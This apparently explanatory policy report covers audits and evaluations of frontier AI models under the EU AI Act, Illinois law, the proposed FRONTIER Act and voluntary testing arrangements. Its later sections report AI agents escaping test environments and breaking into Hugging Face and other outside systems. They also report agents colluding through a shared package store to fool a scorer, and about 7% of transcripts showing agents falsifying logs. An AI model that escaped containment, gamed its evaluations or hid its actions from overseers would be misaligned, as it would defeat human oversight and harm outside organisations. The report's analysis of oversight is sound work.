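The first formal power, in Article 91, lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information for the panel's work. These requests could cover much of what an auditor would want to know about training data, internal tests and release procedures, although the developer writes the answers.

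Article 92 lets the AI Office check those answers against the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation in two situations:

- The information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act.
- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it starts an evaluation. An evaluation to check compliance normally follows a request for information, but an evaluation of systemic risk does not have to.

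Outsiders have only limited ways to trigger these powers. Article 89 lets a "downstream provider", a company that builds a system on someone else's model, complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. The pump software's supplier qualifies, but the water company and the university researcher do not. The AI Office also opened a public complaint form, but it excludes complaints about model developers' main duties (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in the model could still write to the AI Office or the scientific panel, but neither would have to start an evaluation.

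### An evaluation step by step

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the details. An evaluation that ended in a fine would go roughly as follows.

1. **The access decision.** The Commission adopts a decision that sets out what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can also set minimum speeds, so that the developer can't comply on paper with a connection too slow to run the tests. The developer can ask for more time, but has to give reasons before the deadline passes.
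2. **The access itself.** The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. The access may include everything that the developer's own employees have, and the regulation does not make that the upper limit. It does have to suit the purpose of the evaluation.
3. **Logging.** The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that could read the test questions might train the model to pass them.
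4. **Independent experts.** The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint outsiders. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The developer can object to an expert with reasons, but has no veto.
5. **Interim measures.** If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can, for example, keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the developer appears to have broken the Act.
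6. **Proceedings and preliminary findings.** The Commission opens proceedings if it is considering a fine. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, with other people's secrets removed.
7. **The decision.** The Commission either fines the developer or closes the case. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must hear that company before closing them. It can reopen a case later, for instance if the developer gave it false information.

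The Commission can demand information and access to evaluate a model without first opening proceedings, then decide whether there is a case for a fine. It must impose any fine within five years of the conduct in question. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent on court challenges.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by keeping evaluators out. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

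On paper, this access is deeper than any outside evaluator of a closed frontier model is known to have had by January 2026. The right to change the system's state while it runs seems to cover steering, and the employee-level clause would cover the developer's own steering tools. If regulators also requested training data and internal reports under Article 91, their access could match AL3, the deepest level that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose.

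The Commission would find the highest levels of assurance harder to reach. Brundage and colleagues' AAL-3 covers a whole company, whereas an Article 92 evaluation covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly gives the Commission the right to enter a developer's offices and search its files, although the Omnibus gave the AI Office that right for the AI systems it supervises. The Commission could probably find a dangerous capability in a named model more easily than an undisclosed training run.

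### What critics of the draft asked for and got

The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation in spring 2026. Risto Uuk replied for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. His *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) strongly supported the access powers, the logging rule and the interim measures. It also made seven recommendations, but the final text met few of them.

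| What the institute asked for | What the final regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations | Every expert must make a declaration; the regulation doesn't mention publication |
| The Commission must remove an expert who loses their independence | The Commission may end an appointment if independence comes into serious doubt, security fails, or the developer proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria |
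| Cooling-off periods before and after an appointment | None; the Commission takes into account contracts with developers from at least the previous 12 months |
| Interim measures at any stage, expressly including models already on the market | Interim measures before proceedings open; no express mention of models already on the market |
| Confidentiality for the identity of companies that complain | General protection for confidential information, with no specific rule for complainants |
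| Grounds and maximum amounts for periodic penalties | References to such penalties, but no grounds or amounts |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluation periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk | No rule on duration |
| Access to versions of the model without safeguards | No mention of such versions |

The missing cooling-off periods matter more at the end of an appointment than at the start. Uuk wanted no restrictions based on past jobs until August 2028, because so few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The Commission already has to consider an expert's recent contracts, so its approach could be stricter than his for the next two years. But nothing in the final regulation stops an expert from evaluating a developer's model and joining that developer the following month. Uuk had proposed a 12-month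 ban on such moves, starting immediately, because an expert who hopes for a job may write a more favourable report.

Because the Commission has no duty to publish its findings, it could evaluate the model behind the pump schedule, find a serious weakness and settle the matter with the developer without telling the water company that depends on the model. It could publish a summary that leaves out trade secrets, but it doesn't have to. When the AI Office rules on a breach by one of the systems it supervises, however, it must publish the decision, and it is hard to see why regulators should have more discretion over models.

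The omission of versions without safeguards may matter less than it seems, because a developer's safety staff often use such versions. If employees have that access, the Commission can argue that it is entitled to the same. A developer could object that a version it never released is a different model from the one under evaluation. The Commission would have a good answer, because the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, but an explicit rule would have prevented the dispute.

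Uuk's point about complainants deserves more attention. The pump software's supplier can't operate without the developer's model, so if it complains and the developer finds out, it risks worse access, higher prices or the end of its contract. The supplier could ask the Commission to keep its name confidential, but the regulation doesn't guarantee that. A supplier in that position will probably not complain, even though it is the only company in the chain with a formal right to do so.

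### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he also reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

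The Commission asked two sets of questions, which later accounts sometimes conflate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described both in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models, which it did not name, about security. Some reports date the requests to 1 September, when the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

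The security questions dealt directly with audits. The Commission asked how much access the developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. It also asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't make this distinction, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentle first step.

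The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His first claim was too broad, since the high-risk duties had not yet begun, but it fairly described the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

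An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it. The AI Office sent its requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

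Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover an accident during an internal test of an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that developers of models with systemic risk must address risks from development as well as use, an argument that is strongest when a released model was involved. If the developer's argument succeeded, the Commission would have trouble using Article 92 to examine models that a company runs only internally, which are already the hardest for outsiders to see.

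In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk writes in his newsletter that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The newsletter also covers an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their best argument is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. More written questions won't do that, because the company under investigation writes the answers.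 An evaluation could at least check test results, but the AI Office would need enough skilled people to run one.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92, ordered interim measures or fined a developer.

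## Laws that make developers hire an auditor

The AI Office needs its own skilled staff or outside experts to evaluate a model, while Illinois leaves inspection to independent auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law also known as SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to hire one every year, open its records to that auditor and publish the result. The state sets the rules for the audit and can sue a developer that breaks them.

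Companies have long had their accounts audited this way. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by a group that campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The risk of collapse evidently didn't stop the firm from approving them. The arrangement appeals to states because they need few experts and the developer pays, but the developer also picks the auditor, and officials see only the documents they receive.

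Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes Illinois as the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit.

### Which developers and which risks

The Illinois thresholds match California's: more than 10²⁶ computing operations (including later fine-tuning) and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear as late as 2029.

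Also from 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

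The audit therefore leaves out most of what worries the water company. If the model produced a bad pump schedule that let dirty groundwater into the mains and made 200 people seriously ill, that would be a mistake, which is probably none of those three things. The definition could apply if the model attacked the company's control network on its own initiative.

### What the auditor can see

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires developers to follow the framework, publish reports with new models, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to check whether developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section.

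The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These limits make leaks less likely but the work harder, because an auditor without notes can't easily compare a test log from March with a release decision from June.

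The Act mentions only materials, so the auditor has no express right to interview staff or query a model. An auditor could argue that it can't judge compliance without doing both, but it would have to persuade the company that hired it. An audit without interviews would probably fall short of Brundage and colleagues' moderate level of assurance, which typically relies on interviews to catch policies that staff ignore.

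Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", limit how many years one auditor can serve, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must include:

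1. whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power
4. the names of everyone who worked on the audit
5. the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
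6. the methods it used and the kinds of information it reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The sixth item lets readers judge how deep the audit went. It would be more useful if the auditor also had to list what it asked for and didn't get.

### Why the state sees only a redacted copy

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If officials ask for the report, the developer must give them access to it "with redactions". Cooley writes that the developer must provide "the audit report" to both offices, which is broader than the statute requires.

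The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the Act gives officials no right to read it.

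If an auditor found that forty contractors could copy the model's weights, although the framework promised to limit access to five employees, the developer could redact the details on cybersecurity grounds. The attorney general would then learn that the developer had deviated from its framework but not how severely. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Officials would also struggle to challenge an excessive redaction without seeing what was under it. They might get the full text through a lawsuit or their general powers of investigation, but they would first need a reason to seek it.

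Illinois gave up a lot of oversight for a fairly small gain in security by keeping the full audit report from state officials. The security concern is serious, since a description of weak points in a developer's security would be valuable to thieves. But the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. The remaining risk is a leak or a hack, and officials could avoid most of it by reading the report at the developer's office, as the auditor may have to do.

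### What a developer risks

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at the moderate level costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of that revenue, and the bad publicity would probably do more harm.

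A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so the auditor's findings can have legal consequences. The Act doesn't list refusing access to the auditor as a separate violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit done without the necessary materials doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. A developer might have its lawyers run a private practice audit before the auditor arrives. That could get faults fixed sooner but also keep the most damaging analysis out of the published record.

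### Following a framework is not the same as being safe

A developer's framework might promise that every new model will be tested for its ability to attack water utilities, and that three executives will review the result before release. If the test shows that a model can carry out such an attack, and the executives review the result and release the model anyway, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. If another developer has a harmless model but runs one promised test a week late, its auditor would have to consider whether to report a deviation.

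The Illinois General Assembly requires each framework to address ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. It does not say how low a risk must be or how well the weights must be protected. A developer can face a penalty for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, so its lawyers have a good reason to keep the promises vague.

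Compliance is much easier to audit than safety. An auditor can usually check a record to see whether the three executives met. But there is no agreed measure of when a frontier model is safe enough, and even a careful evaluation can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. A compliance audit can still expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that the developer doesn't follow, but "independently audited under Illinois law" does not mean that a model is safe.

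### Outside testing under the EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to testing safety than the Illinois audit, which checks the company's conduct. Developers choose whether to sign the code, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to testing those models themselves and having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too.

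The commitment has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

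Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer first decides whether they apply. The exception for similarly safe models depends on the developer's own comparison. Developers could come to use the exception for a failed search often, because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that uses either exception has to justify it to the AI Office, which can then ask questions or evaluate the model itself. Illinois has no regulator with comparable powers to check an auditor's work.

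### Who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but doesn't license them. They must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are extensive for company accounts, but few exist for frontier AI. The Transparency Coalition considers NIST's voluntary framework, which the US standards agency published in 2023, the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is another, but neither document explains in detail how to audit a frontier developer's safety tests.

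California has worked on the supply of auditors instead, with two 2026 measures. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. On this account, neither measure makes developers hire an auditor.

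An auditor that examines a San Francisco developer's records to satisfy Illinois law may well have to register in California first. The ban's reach depends on how California defines an AI audit. A broad definition could cover a university researcher who tests a chatbot and publishes the results, even though the law is meant to encourage scrutiny.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of verification organisations and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

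### The federal plan to judge whether safeguards are good enough

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. The draft would have made every developer with revenue above $500 million hire a licensed verification organisation to check its compliance with the law and assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

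In July they and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the compliance audit from the adequacy assessment, which it requires only of the very largest developers. Its compliance audit provisions copy much of the Illinois wording but give the auditor more access.

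| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's size | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework and the disclosure rules? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
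| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the government receives | A redacted report | A redacted report, plus an unredacted copy for the Commerce Department | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

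The last two rows matter most because a developer can't tone down an assessment before officials see it, and refusing access for a month could cost the developer $30 million.

The adequacy assessment also leads more directly to action. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the proposed fixes are enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's release, development or internal use.

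*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, calls this kind of verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves", as opposed to an audit of a lab's promises. It was written by an advocate at Fathom, which promotes the verification-organisation model. The comparison is too generous. Every car in a given crash test hits the same barrier at the same speed, whereas under the bill each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. The verifier would have access to the developer's systems and could test a model, but its main job under the bill is to judge the developer's policies and safeguards.

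The standard is also hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a very useful model could pass while posing a risk that most people would reject. The bill gives this political judgement to a private company that the developer pays.

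The Commerce Department could license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved later fell short, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

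Fathom welcomes the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers, but there may be no market for some time. The duty to get an adequacy assessment begins a year after the department licenses the first verifier with room for a client, and it never begins if nobody qualifies.

### Whether federal law would override Illinois

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with a federal one. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It exempted general laws and laws about what happens once a model is released. Illinois could have argued that these exemptions covered its release reports, but its audit of how developers manage risk would have been harder to defend. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan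 did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state laws that impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve states' powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. It would probably pre-empt the Illinois audit requirement. The sponsors say in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that they want a single standard instead of "a patchwork of state regulations".

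A developer gains little from paying for several slightly different audits of the same framework. The Illinois Act addresses this by letting the state designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter rules on audits and incident reporting. A developer that follows the designated law then counts as complying with the Illinois Act. This avoids duplicate audits and still lets a state act when Congress doesn't.

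As of September 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills, or versions of them, may have moved faster, but none of those that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the federal compliance audits would begin a year later, and the Illinois audit might never take place. If it doesn't, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will be those under the Illinois law, and state officials will read versions that the developers have redacted.

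## Access by agreement: government testers and invited evaluators

Until the Illinois audit duty starts in 2028, most outside inspection of frontier models in the United States happens by agreement with the developer. An agreement can go further than the Illinois law, which gives an auditor access to documents but no express right to question staff or test a model. But the developer helps decide which questions are in scope, and it can often edit what the evaluator publishes.

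### Government testers in the US and UK

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

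CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. If a statute had given CAISI its access, Congress would have had to vote on any change.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. Anthropic published some of the institute's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, but the institute publishes its own reports too. On 4 August 2026, it reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability.

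According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If each run carried the same risk, a tester who did only three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no such actions.

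The report was awkward for both sides because Anthropic's model had misbehaved and the institute had given it the internet access that let it reach outsiders. Such access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is. The incident is a good argument for letting government testers publish, because other testers could have made the same mistake. It also shows that mistakes in the test environment are more dangerous when the model runs without safeguards.

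CAISI's agreements are about national security, and the institute was testing for hacking. The water company can learn from such tests whether a model might help someone attack its network, but not whether the model will keep its tanks full.

### Thirty days of early access

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers to share their most advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that developers would give the US government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats the shorter period as a concession to the industry.

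Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Newsday quotes a White House post describing the order as a process for developers to share models "voluntarily".

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice and far more than the three that some testers got in 2026. Ninety days would have given testers about 64 working days, enough to design new tests as well as run existing ones. Government testing will still improve a great deal if developers grant the 30 days, but a developer racing a competitor to release a model can decline or offer only a week.

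Unusually, the order includes infrastructure operators. A water company, for example, could use a new model to search its control systems for weaknesses before attackers get the model. This fits the order's focus on cybersecurity, and it might be more useful to a small utility than any audit report.

Early access would be much less useful for auditing the pump software. By the 3/*n* rule, thirty daily schedules without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 10. The supplier also controls how the software uses the model, so the water company could test the new model thoroughly and still not know what its supplier will do with it.

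A water company also has trouble finding out how the order affects it, because the administration kept the voluntary framework supporting the order confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which campaigns on AI policy, hosts the letter.

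The government has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as its test questions and any weaknesses it finds. It is harder to see why it should hide its rules on which operators get access, how long testers have, and what happens if they find something dangerous. An operator that doesn't know these rules can't hire staff in time to use the access, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer that claims to follow the framework does.

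### Evaluators with employee-like access

METR carried out a more intrusive kind of voluntary inspection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside their companies might escape control. The companies gave METR access to internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and approved what METR disclosed.

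In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. Every frontier company would host a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan immediately.

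Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge's value depends on who counts as independent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic sets its own test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The test is sensible, but the company being evaluated applies it.

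The arrangement with METR began by 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others.

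*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the access began, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The last point most weakens Amodei's comparison, since Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

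Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. That protection is much weaker than a legal right, and it would be weakest when METR had found something that could harm Anthropic more than the embarrassment would. METR also can't order Anthropic to delay a model. SE Gyges is therefore right that METR is no substitute for a regulator, but an evaluator without authority can still reveal facts.

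An outside evaluator's request for records can expose gaps in a company's own investigation. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed and METR had not yet analysed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

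### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

After agents in one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

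Each agent had to break into a target program by exploiting one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that this was impossible for 30–40% of the targets, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

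Logs may be an unreliable basis for auditing AI agents. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record to show one command while they ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators said they couldn't rule out more skilful tampering, which might have left no trace.

#### How the investigators got enough data

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how agents carried out the attack, but it is a poor guide to how many agents did not take part. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for traces of the message board. They already had some of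 these.

The investigators then checked how complete this evidence was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who depends on records chosen by the inspected company could run a similar check. For instance, the water company could pick 100 pump commands from its own control system and ask the supplier for the log entry behind each one.

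OpenAI also let the investigators question nine of its researchers, gave them the agents' raw reasoning and supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing. METR took no payment.

Even so, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

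#### What the agreement left out

The investigation covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. One of the questions, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, came from OpenAI. Redwood Research (2026) describes the agreed subject as the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, with everything else out of scope. The exclusions included:

- agents' use of similar message boards during training, which OpenAI says went back to May
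- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were good enough

A regulator would probably start with the last two. The investigators could explain in detail what happened during one week in July, but they had no mandate to find out whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent another attack.

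They also couldn't experiment on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, even for its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the agents on solvable tasks to see whether they would still cheat.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

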